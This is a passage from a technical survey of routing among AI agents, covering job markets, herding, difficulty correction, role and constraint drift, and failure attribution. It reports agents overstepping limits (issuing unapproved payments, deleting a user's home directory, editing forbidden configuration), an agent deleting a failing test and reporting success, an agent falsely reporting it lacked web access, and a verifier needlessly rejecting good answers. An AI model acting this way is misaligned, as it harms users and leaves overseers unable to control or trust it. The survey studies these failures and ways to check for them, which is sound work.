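Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated such a market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform awards jobs by price and reputation, with some randomness, and calculates a separate reputation for each type of job using a version of the beta formula. Chiu and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the work was shared. It is 0 when all agents get the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. With 100 agents acting at random, it was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. Software agents can work on many jobs at once, so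 the best-rated agent can take most of the work when there is only one type of job. When there are many types, different agents can lead in different types.

These figures come from formulas, not from language models doing real work, and Chiu and colleagues warn against reading them as forecasts. Inequality doesn't necessarily mean misallocation, since a market that gives most of its work to the best agent may be working well. Agents can also recover from a bad start more easily in the simulation than with an ordinary router, because they can improve their reputation without being hired. Those that train, or that bid and win nothing, take a public test that updates it.

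In another experiment, eight language models and two fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds. The work was still simulated, but the models chose their own bids. No agent came close to dominating the market. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest share, at 15.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick the smallest, at 3.7%. A limit of three jobs per agent per round probably helped to spread the work. Reputation didn't decide the winner. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same reputation as GPT-OSS-120B but a share of only 10.9%. GPT-OSS-120B charged much less, with winning bids averaging 55% of the posted budget, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

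#### Newcomers

A new agent has the same problem as an unlucky one, because it has no record to attract work. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that guarantees newcomers some visibility. It multiplies a usage score x, based on how often other agents call an agent, by a competence score y, based on how well those calls went:

rank ∝ xᵖ y¹⁻ᵖ

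The setting p determines how much usage counts. Each score also includes a baseline that doesn't depend on past calls, so agent j's usage score is always at least (1 − α)vⱼ, where 1 − α is the baseline's weight in the score and vⱼ is the agent's share of the baseline. With 100 agents, equal shares and α = 0.85, this minimum is 0.15% of the total.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated 100 agents, with a highly competent newcomer joining in round 18 of 40. With equal baselines, the newcomer rose gradually as results came in. With a small boost for newcomers, it appeared in the rankings immediately and rose faster. The results cover a single newcomer and are shown only as curves, without numerical values.

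An agent with a guaranteed place in the ranking may still get no work, because a router that always picks the top agent would never choose one with 0.15% of the score. The simulated agents chose partly at random and had a noisy estimate of each agent's true competence. A real router has no such estimate for an agent it has never used, so newcomers would probably rise more slowly outside the simulation.

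#### Herding

Popularity can attract work even when it says little about quality. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this on real language models, although with songs instead of tasks. Each agent saw 48 unfamiliar song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents in total, each with its own persona. For each model there were 17 separate "worlds":

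- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents each, every agent also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.
- In another eight worlds of 720, the titles were also sorted by that number.

When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from those they made independently. This shift was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with people when the list was unsorted, and four times as large when it was sorted. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. People's later choices were closer to the independent ranking than their earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. With sorted lists, the language models showed no such trend on average.

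More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough because the people heard different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Choosing a song also has no right answer, whereas a router can check whether a refund reached the right account. Still, a language model that routes tasks might well choose an agent because of a line such as "used 4,000 times" in its listing. A safer design shows the router each agent's success rate and the number of tasks behind it, but not how often others chose the agent.

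### When strong agents get the hard tasks

An agent with easier work can have a better record than a stronger agent, as in the earlier comparison of agents X and Y. A router can cause this itself by sending the hardest tasks to its best agent.

Suppose a company handles 100 simple refunds and 100 disputed ones a month. Its router sends 80 of the disputed refunds to the stronger of two agents and 80 of the simple ones to the weaker:

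| | Simple refunds | Disputed refunds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 19 of 20 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 79 of 100 |
| Weaker agent | 72 of 80 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 83 of 100 |

If the router relies on the overall rate, it will swap the agents' work the next month. At the same success rates, the stronger agent then succeeds on 91 of its 100 tasks and the weaker one on 62, a total of 153 instead of 162. The stronger agent now has the higher overall rate again, so the router swaps back. It could alternate indefinitely, doing worse every second month.

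To correct for difficulty, the router can calculate how each agent would do on the same mix of tasks:

adjusted rate = Σ (share of all tasks at difficulty d) × (agent's success rate at difficulty d)

Half of the refunds are simple and half are disputed, so the stronger agent's adjusted rate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%, and the weaker agent's is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 55% = 72.5%. When assigning a refund, the router should use each agent's rate for that kind of refund. The adjusted rate is useful for comparing the agents overall, for example to decide which one to retire.

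The correction depends on someone rating each task's difficulty before the work starts. If people label a refund "difficult" because an agent failed at it, the correction will discount failures it should count. The correction also fails if the router sends every disputed refund to the stronger agent, because the formula then has no rate for the weaker agent on those refunds.

### Whether a router's log poisons its successor

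Companies often train a new router on the log of the old one, which could pass on the old router's mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Routing*, argue that this need not happen. They describe a commercial system that chooses a model for each step of an agent's work, so it is model routing. Their log separates the router's choice from the outcome, which comes from tests, tool errors and actual costs. If the old router gave a hard step to a weak model, the log records a failure, and the new router learns to avoid that choice instead of copying it. They set five conditions:

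1. Coverage: the log has results for alternative choices in similar situations.
2. Correction for selection: the training allows for the fact that the old router decided what got into the log.
3. Variety: the log contains both successes and failures.
4. Credit: each step's choice can be connected to the final result of a long task.
5. Reliable checks: the test of success is hard to fool.

The argument works for bad choices that the old router made, but not for good choices it never made, because the log contains no record of them. In the unlucky-start example, the log separates choices from outcomes and records every outcome correctly, yet the router still favours the weaker agent. Coverage is therefore the most important condition, and selective feedback makes it the hardest to meet.

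In their experiments, Liu and colleagues compare the cost and quality of their router with those of fixed models. They don't test the argument, because they don't follow a series of routers trained on one another's logs. As a safeguard, they sensibly propose releasing a new router only if it lowers cost at the same quality or raises quality within the same budget, and otherwise going back to the old one.

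### Ways to fill the gaps in the log

#### Random trials

The simplest remedy is to choose an agent at random for a small share of tasks. If the router in the first example does this 5% of the time, the stronger agent gets about 25 tasks per 1,000. It needs roughly 11 more results at its usual success rate to overtake the weaker one, so the router starts to favour it after about 450 tasks instead of almost never. After that, the random choices cause about 2.5 extra failures per 1,000 tasks, because half of them go to the weaker agent.

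Those failures lose real money, however. By the earlier estimates, an irreversible $1,800 payment has an expected loss of $245 with finance agent A and $360 with B. Each random trial of B would therefore cost an extra $115 on average, and a single failure could cost the full $1,800. An uncertainty bonus carries the same risk.

#### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, a second agent works on the same task but its actions don't take effect. While A handles the refund, B could prepare its own version, and a program could compare both with the payment records. A shadow run is the only remedy that gives the router two results for the same live task. Liu and colleagues also suggest replaying old tasks with other models. When their system runs several models on one step to combine their answers, it gets such comparisons as a by-product.

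A shadow run uses extra computing and can't show what would have happened next, such as how the customer would have replied. It is safe only if the shadow agent has no working payment credentials.

#### Reweighting

Reweighting uses the log that already exists. The router records the probability with which it chose each agent, and an analyst later divides each success by that probability, so that rare choices count for more:

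estimated success rate of a = (1/n) Σ (success ÷ probability of choosing a), summed over the tasks that a handled

Here n is the total number of tasks across all agents. In the refund example, suppose the router chose the stronger agent with probability 0.2 for simple refunds and 0.8 for disputed ones. The estimate for the stronger agent is (19/0.2 + 60/0.8) / 200 = (95 + 75) / 200 = 85%, the same as the adjusted rate. The estimate for the weaker agent is (72/0.8 + 11/0.2) / 200 = 72.5%. The analyst doesn't need to know which refunds were difficult, because the logged probabilities already reflect difficulty.

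Reweighting fails if the router never chose an agent for some kind of task, because there are no results to reweight. The estimate is also erratic when the router had only a very small chance of choosing the agent. If that chance was 1%, a single lucky success counts as 100. A "doubly robust" estimate, which Liu and colleagues also mention, is less erratic because it starts from a prediction for every task and uses the reweighted results only to correct it.

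#### Which remedies suit irreversible tasks

| Remedy | Main weakness | For irreversible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Some tasks go to a worse agent | Unsafe |
| Uncertainty bonus | Favours the least-known agent | Unsafe |
| Shadow runs | Extra computing, no view of later events | Safe if the shadow agent can't act |
| Reweighting | Needs random choices in the log | Safe to calculate, but unsafe to collect data for |
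| Tests before deployment | May not resemble real work | Safe on practice accounts |

Reweighting can't replace random trials, because it needs some of the choices in the log to be random. A company that rules out random choices for large refunds can't use it to compare agents on those refunds. Instead, the company could let B handle real refunds of $20, where a mistake costs little, and run it in shadow on the large ones. The small refunds would show whether B can complete a payment, and the shadow runs would show whether it gets the amount and recipient right on large refunds. The router should apply the authority filter before making any random choice, so that a trial never gives an agent a refund above its limit.

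## What happens when agents drift from their roles?

A router can have good evidence about its agents and still choose badly if they have changed since it collected that evidence. Three changes could matter for the $1,800 refund:

| What changes | Example | What the router observes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's function | The billing agent has the job of checking for a duplicate charge. After a long exchange, it promises the customer a refund | A finished check, logged as a success |
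| The agent's scope | The manager wants the refund prepared but not paid. After two handovers the instruction has become "handle the refund", and finance agent A pays it | A refund completed sooner than usual |
| The agent's competence | The company replaces the model behind finance agent A, and the new one mistakes separate purchases for duplicates | The same description and the same 18 successes in 20, then more failures |

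The agent card stays the same in every case. Only the loss of competence reliably lowers the success rate. An agent that pays without waiting for approval finishes faster, so a router that ranks agents by speed or completed tasks would send it more work.

### Taking over another agent's function

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift as a turn in which an agent breaches its role contract, a written list of what the role must and must not do. The message may still be sensible. In one example, an Executor, which may only carry out approved work, offers to "update the shared memory to mark this request as approved".

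Agents may drift because their role prompts stay the same length while the shared conversation fills up with planning, checking and other agents' work, which they start to imitate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews related findings on single models, including an experiment in which the models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

#### Measuring the drift

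Maliha and colleagues took conversations from two benchmarks for teams of agents. Neither benchmark labels role drift, so they used a fixed rubric to label turns as stable or drifted. They scored each turn in four ways. An encoder turned the message and its context into a unit vector, and each role had its own region of the vector space, built from the role's description and examples of in-role behaviour.

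- Deviation is the part of z outside the agent's own region, ‖(I − P)z‖², where P projects onto that region.
- Leakage is the part of z inside the other roles' regions, ‖Qz‖², where Q projects onto those.
- The speech-act score rises when a message does something the role may not do, such as delegating.
- The contract score counts prohibited behaviours that are present and required ones that are missing.

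The total, which they call role-drift energy, is:

E = deviation + leakage + 0.5 × speech acts + 0.75 × contract

| Average score | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.36 | 1.47 |

Deviation and leakage had a correlation of 0.76. Maliha and colleagues conclude that drifting agents tend to move towards another agent's role, not just away from their own.

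That is plausible, but part of the correlation comes from how the scores are defined. If a team had only two roles, verifying and planning, at right angles in a two-dimensional space, a verifier's message with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would have a deviation of 0.8² = 0.64 and the same leakage. The two scores would match for every message, whatever the agents did. The link is looser with ten roles and a larger space, but the 0.76 correlation would be more informative alongside the correlation for randomly chosen regions of the same size. Maliha and colleagues also don't report how many turns they labelled or who labelled them.

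#### Correcting the message

Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), their remedy, rewrites each message before the other agents receive it. It first looks within the agent's own region for the vector z′ that minimises:

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first term keeps the new message close to the original, and the second steers it away from other roles. For the verifier above, the target is (0.6, 0), which keeps the verifying and drops the planning. A language model then rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract, and ATC scores the result again. In its corrected message, the Executor says it will act only after the Memory-Writer has updated the record and the Verifier has confirmed the approval.

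The hardest test used twelve agents built on at least five families of models. These are the results on EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office workflows:

| Team | Tasks completed | Turns judged in role |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% |
| Fixed order of communication | 66.8% | 78.2% |
| ATC | 76.4% | 93.5% |

Across three benchmarks and three types of team, ATC completed 5.4 to 9.6 points more tasks than the best alternative. It also reduced drift energy to 0.11, from 0.29 with a fixed order, but this is weaker evidence because ATC works by correcting the same things that drift energy measures.

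#### Drift in longer conversations

An agent that leaves its role may also have lost track of its task. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) used language models, mainly GPT-5.5, to label 14,832 turns from conversations among ten agents. They compared the agents' internal activations with patterns for the task, the role and the current state of the work. In drifted turns, the average match fell from about 0.80 to 0.43, by nearly the same amount for all three.

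Agents can also abandon their role and mirror the agent they are talking to. If the customer uses an agent too, a finance agent might end up arguing for the customer's refund instead of assessing it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Salesforce in which this happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the domain. It appeared as conversations grew past about seven turns, and requiring structured responses reduced the rate to 9%.

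### Scope that widens as instructions pass along

An agent can stay within its function and still exceed its instructions, because somebody shortened them on the way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift: a safety rule is still present at the start of the work but no longer governs the action that matters. They describe five overlapping modes, with examples from coding agents:

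| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Authority drift | Read-only inspection becomes permission to edit the production configuration |
| Information-flow drift | A secret key ends up in a message between agents |
| Accountability drift | The log shows that an agent deleted a file, but not why it was allowed to |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success |

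Authority drift is the kind of drift most relevant to routing. Suppose a user wants a login bug fixed and forbids changes to the production configuration. Each agent then takes a step that looks reasonable to it. The lead agent asks a helper to inspect the configuration for clues, the helper reports a wrong setting, the lead lists "configuration problem" among the open items in its summary, and the next agent edits the file.

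Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded traces to test ways of stopping leaks of private data, but they didn't measure authority drift. A filter on final answers cut the share of traces with leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% of traces still exposed private data in internal messages or shared memory. Checking every message and memory write as well reduced that 68.8% to 4.6%.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does measure it, using 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions for later approval. In one task, agents must check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves. The agents have the tools to both prepare and issue payments, and nobody tries to trick them.

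| Structure | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| One agent | At most 1% |
| Peers that hand work to each other | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% |

Going from one level to three raised task completion by only 4.6 points. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Peer networks were safer but completed fewer tasks, 86.1% against 97.1% for the hierarchies.

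Xu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to clean up one project directory, but a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

### A new model behind the same role

A company can replace an agent's model but keep the agent's name, description and track record. The old model's results then count towards the estimate of the new model's performance, and this error lasts longer when the record is longer.

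Suppose the new model behind finance agent A succeeds on only 60% of refunds. A's record is 18 of 20, so on average its beta estimate falls below B's 0.80 after about seven more refunds. If the record had been 450 of 500, this would take about 247 refunds, of which about 99 would fail. A longer record therefore makes the estimate slower to reflect a decline. If the new model is better than the old one but A's estimate is still below B's, selective feedback may prevent the estimate from ever reflecting the improvement.

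A new model can also change how well an agent respects limits. When Xu and colleagues combined a strong lead agent with weaker models in the executing roles, the team took unauthorised actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team of only strong models. A company that switches its finance agents to a cheaper model could see a similar increase, even if the new model does well when tested alone.

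### How common drift is

The most alarming estimate comes from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which projects that task success falls by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. The figure comes from a simulation, so it is a hypothesis about long-running agents rather than a measurement of them, though the paper's discussion of limitations confusingly describes the data as coming from real financial applications. Rath modelled 847 workflows, with synthetic labels for correct answers, and compared those that scored low on a stability index with those that scored high. The index includes human interventions and new kinds of error, so unstable workflows were bound to look worse on some of the outcomes.

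*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied runs of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Disobeying a role accounted for only 1.5% of the failures it labelled. If a team of agents failed on half its tasks and each failure had one cause, role disobedience would make it fail on fewer than one task in 100.

In the ATC experiments, by contrast, a judge found 32.6% of turns out of role when the mixed team of twelve had only role prompts. The two figures count different things, so they are compatible. A verifier that suggests a plan has left its role, but if the plan is good, the task still succeeds and there is no failure to label. Cemri and colleagues also have separate categories for related problems, and some cases of widening scope could fall under these, for example as disobeying the task's instructions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*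 (2026) points out that the systems they studied have a shared orchestrator and workspace. For agents with separate private information, it lists distortion of scope as a separate failure.

Agents therefore seem to depart from their roles often in small ways, but people seem to trace few failures to these departures. A company could tolerate this for most work. The rarity of traced failures is a poor guide to the risk in payments, where a single out-of-role message can promise a customer $1,800.

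### How a router can respond

#### Checking outputs against a contract

ATC can enforce a role contract even when a model's internals are hidden. A simpler option is to apply fixed rules at each handover, as in *Maat* (2026), although the paper describes the evidence for its role-boundary check as still limited. Both approaches require someone to write a contract for every role and update it when the role changes.

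The overhead of ATC is hard to judge. Maliha and colleagues report 15.2 model calls per task, compared with 12.4 for role prompts alone, and about a third more time. Yet rewriting every message should nearly double the number of calls. They also report 132,800 generated tokens per task, but 15.2 calls at their limit of 512 tokens per turn would produce fewer than 8,000. A company should measure the overhead on its own tasks. It can reduce this overhead by rewriting only messages with high drift energy. Correcting 47% of turns still gave a task success rate of 73.9%, compared with 76.4% for correcting them all.

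Corrections can also do harm. In an audit of turns where roles legitimately overlapped, 5.6% of ATC's corrections were harmful. Quadrupling λ raised this to 18.4%.

A contract check misses agents that follow their role too strictly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting good answers because it gives its own job more weight than the team's goal. The researchers added a supervising agent to watch for this. In a five-role team, an untrained supervisor made results worse, while one trained by reinforcement learning improved them by 5.34 points. Asking a general-purpose model to supervise the others may therefore do more harm than good.

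#### Expiring the track record

The router can store the versions of the model, instructions and tools with each result, and start a new record when any of them changes. This prevents 450 old successes from hiding a replacement's failures.

Discarding the old record would create a new cold start. Finance agent A's estimate would drop to 0.5, well below B's 0.80, even if the new model were better. Keeping a tenth of the old record would give A 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures, for an estimate of 0.70. This compromise suits minor updates, but after a major one it makes more sense to test the agent before it handles real refunds.

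Expiry doesn't help with changes the router never detects, such as an outside provider switching models without a new version number. It also doesn't help when an agent drifts during a conversation, because its model and instructions haven't changed.

#### Testing again at intervals

Regular tests can catch unannounced changes. Suppose each of the four agents must get at least 16 of 20 practice tasks right every week, for a total of 80 runs. An agent whose success rate has fallen to 60% fails the test 95% of the time. One that has slipped from 92% to 85% still passes 83% of the time, so small declines mostly go unnoticed. Even a large decline can do damage for a week before a test catches it.

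*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times and found that if an agent overstepped its authority on a task at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of that task's runs, on average. Running many different tasks once should therefore reveal more than running a few tasks repeatedly.

Tests usually start with a fresh copy of the agent, so they can show that its competence has changed but tend to miss role drift that builds up over many turns. A test must include a long exchange with other agents to detect that drift. A router can also limit drift by restarting an agent from its original instructions, but the agent then loses what it has learned about the case. Rath proposes doing this when an agent's stability score falls and projects a 63% reduction in drift, but that figure comes only from the same simulation.

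#### Enforcing permissions outside the agent

If the billing agent's credentials limit payments to $500, it can't pay $1,800 even if it drifts from its role. But the permissions take effort to set up and maintain, and they block some work when they are too narrow.

Permissions are usually broader than the task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes the actions a platform allows from the actions an agent's instructions assign to it. An action that changes something and is allowed but not assigned is a violation that access control won't stop. For example, finance agent A is permitted to pay refunds of up to $5,000. If the manager asks it only to prepare a refund within that limit, its credentials will still let it pay. Tighter permissions would help, but assignments can change hourly, and permissions change much more slowly.

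Xu and colleagues tested two ways of closing this gap. The first compares every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models they tried and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second passes a progressively narrower policy from agent to agent. It blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. A router should therefore keep the manager's exact words and give them to the program that approves the payment, rather than rely on the version that reached the last agent.

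Permissions and payment checks don't cover what an agent tells people. The billing agent can promise a customer $1,800 without having payment rights, so the company also has to check the message before it goes out.

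## Can the cause of a failed task be traced?

Suppose finance agent A pays the $1,800 refund into the wrong account. Several agents worked on the request, and the manager has to find out which one to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a particular run to fail, whereas Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into types. On the most widely used test, the best automatic methods now identify the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step just under half the time. But researchers have tested these methods mainly on mistakes by the agents that do the work, and hardly at all on mistakes by a router.

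### Two definitions of the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The decisive error is the earliest pair (i, t) for which:

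Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run fails. Under their rule, an early mistake isn't the cause if another agent still has the job of catching it.

The two definitions can name different agents:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing agent | Prepares the refund form but copies the wrong account number |
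| 2 | Finance agent A | Is supposed to check the account against the payment records, but skips the check and pays |

The billing agent caused the failure if the cause is the earliest step where a correction would have saved the task, because the right number at step 1 would have been enough. If the cause is instead the last step where the task could still have been saved, the responsible agent is finance agent A, whose check at step 2 could have caught the mistake. The company should probably fix both agents, but the failure usually goes on only one agent's track record.

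The second definition is weak in practice because some later step could have rescued almost any failed run. The labelling rules in *SearchAuditor* (2026) therefore treat the step that set the wrong course as decisive, even if recovery was still possible. The first definition doesn't cover failures that no single correction would fix. For these, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, a web agent returned incomplete information, an orchestrator passed it on, and a third agent made up an answer from it. They attribute the failure to the third agent because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not solved the problem.

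### How well automatic attribution works

Most of this research starts from Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so the answers treated as correct are partly a matter of judgement.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, and best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time, with 14.2% accuracy. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so the step result was barely better than chance.

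Later methods do much better. The table gives their step accuracy on Who&When when every method has the correct answer to the task. The short logs come from teams assembled by a program and average 8.7 steps, while the long ones come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and average 51.6.

| Method | Language model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
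| DCFA (September 2026) | Average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| CoLFA (November 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |

DCFA first lists suspicious steps and maps which steps depend on which. It then uses a language model to predict how correcting particular steps would change the outcome, without rerunning the task.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs and repeated details, such as a number that appears in several messages. It shows the model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method found the right agent in 69.6% of all Who&When logs and the right step in 46.2%. The same model reading the full logs in one pass found the right step in only 28.3%, so the gain since 2025 isn't just due to better models. CoLFA led the next-best method by only about four logs out of 184, and its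 clearer advantage is using far fewer tokens.

Accuracy falls again on longer runs. In 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues identified the exact step that caused the failure in 22% to 24% of cases, using two smaller models without reference answers.

#### Artificial failures are easier

Some much higher scores come from tests on failures that researchers created by inserting an error into a run. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of such runs, but in only 27.1% of failures that had occurred naturally.

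Inserted errors can leave traces that reveal where they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines one dataset in which agents stop writing down their reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. The step that caused a natural failure is also easy to guess in some cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right 88% of the time on one set of airline tasks and 96% on a set of retail tasks. A company should therefore compare any attribution tool with a simple rule like these before trusting its accuracy.

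#### Totals are more reliable than single verdicts

Attributing failures to agents can be useful in aggregate even when individual attributions are often wrong. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A manager could reasonably use such totals to decide which agent to examine first, but not to decide which agent caused a particular wrong refund.

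### When the router chose the wrong agent

Suppose the router sends the $1,800 refund to the billing agent, which can't pay more than $500. The payment fails, and the billing agent tells the customer that no refund is possible. Anyone who reads only the agents' messages will see the billing agent fail, although the first mistake was the router's assignment.

Whether the router is blamed depends partly on whether the log records its decision as a step. If it does, the earliest correction that would have saved the task is choosing finance agent A; otherwise, it is the billing agent returning the request. Under the inevitability rule, the billing agent could be the cause even with a complete log, because it could still have returned the request.

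The main datasets label routing decisions only indirectly. Chen and colleagues include the router in their formal description of a system, as a function g that picks the next agent from the history so far:

a(t) = g(hₜ₋₁)

The TraceElephant paper defines the agent responsible for a failure as the one acting at the step where the failure occurs. A router can therefore be named only if it also takes steps of its own, as an orchestrator does. Orchestrators and planners account for 18% to 29% of the failures in the paper's dataset. These failures include splitting tasks badly, choosing unsuitable agents and coordinating poorly, but the paper does not count the choice of agent separately.

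Who&When has less information about routing. The Magentic-One logs include the orchestrator, so annotators could blame it. The other 126 of the 184 logs don't show how the system chose the next agent to speak. The labelling guidelines also required annotators to pick one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Annotators could easily blame an agent that did as well as it could on a task it should never have received.

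Routing mistakes may also be among the hardest to trace, because they tend to happen early. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, attribution found the exact step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but 8% of those that began in the first third. An unsuitable assignment may not cause a visible problem until several agents have built on the resulting work.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels routing decisions directly, but in only 26 cases. The options are calling a tool, running code, splitting up the task or simply reasoning about it, which are ways of working rather than agent roles. A keyword router chose correctly in 62% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. The test shows that people can label routing decisions separately from their results, but it is too small and too easy to measure how often misroutes cause failures.

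*AgentAsk* (2025) gives the nearest estimate, based on 824 errors in handoffs between agents. Only 6.8% were capability gaps, in which the receiving agent was unsuited to the task. The rest involved missing information, unclear references or corrupted results. This suggests that handoffs go wrong more often because of the information passed on than because of the choice of agent, though such a count would miss cases where the chosen agent could do the work but another would have been a better choice.

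An agent can also fail because it received the right task at the wrong time. In an example from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), one agent asked a quality-assurance agent to test a branch of a software project before creating the branch, so the second agent could not have succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the agent that failed in such cases leads people to repair a component that behaved correctly. The same problem arises when the fault is an out-of-date permission or a decision by the system that assigns the work.

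A task can be misrouted because an agent misreports what it can do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes an agent that said it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have used a script. A router that relied on this claim would have sent the task elsewhere unnecessarily, and fixing only the router would not correct the agent's false claim.

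### Rerunning the task with another agent

Reading a log can suggest that the assignment was at fault, but a stronger test is to change the assignment and see what happens. For the refund, this counterfactual test could work as follows:

1. Restore the customer's records and the conversation to their state just before the router chose. Use a practice copy, so that no real money moves.
2. Give the task to finance agent A with the instructions that the billing agent received, and let the run continue.
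3. Repeat this several times, because results vary from run to run.
4. Rerun the billing agent from the same point the same number of times.
5. Compare the two success rates.

The estimated effect of the assignment is:

effect = success rate with finance agent A − success rate with the billing agent

Step 4 acts as a placebo, since the billing agent might succeed on a second try anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) replayed 62 failed runs from a simulated back office, where a single agent handles refunds, orders and stock. They restarted the runs from randomly chosen steps without correcting anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless correction could have appeared to cause those successes.

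They then had 13 language models each choose one action to replace, and continued every run five times with the new action and five times with the original as a placebo. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and the weakest by 32.3. The differences between models could be due to chance. Some corrections did harm. In one run, none of the five continuations succeeded after the amount of a refund was changed, compared with three of five with the original action.

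The experiment also casts doubt on labels as a measure of attribution. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where runs had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

Canale and Soulis replaced actions rather than agents. Their design should also work for routing, but replacing an agent changes every later step too, so the test can't show which of the new agent's actions changed the outcome.

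#### How many reruns

Five reruns per agent are enough to detect a large difference. If the billing agent fails all five and finance agent A succeeds in all five, luck is an unlikely explanation. If the two agents were equally good and their ten reruns produced five successes, agent A would have all five only once in 252 times.

Smaller differences take more runs to detect. If the billing agent succeeds twice and A four times, the result is weak evidence that A is better, because A would get at least four of the six successes about 26% of the time by luck alone. Extra runs matter most when comparing finance agents A and B, whose success rates are probably close.

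#### When two mistakes combine

A failure can need two corrections. Suppose the router chose the wrong agent and the orchestrator also left the payment reference out of the instructions. Reruns might give these success rates:

| What is corrected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The assignment only | 20% |
| The instructions only | 10% |
| Both | 90% |

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the credit in such cases. A correction's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of corrections. Correcting the assignment adds 20 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 50. Correcting the instructions adds 10 or 70, an average of 40. The two averages add up to the full 90 points. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples, and the number of combinations to rerun grows quickly with the number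 of suspected mistakes.

#### Whether the rerun matches the original

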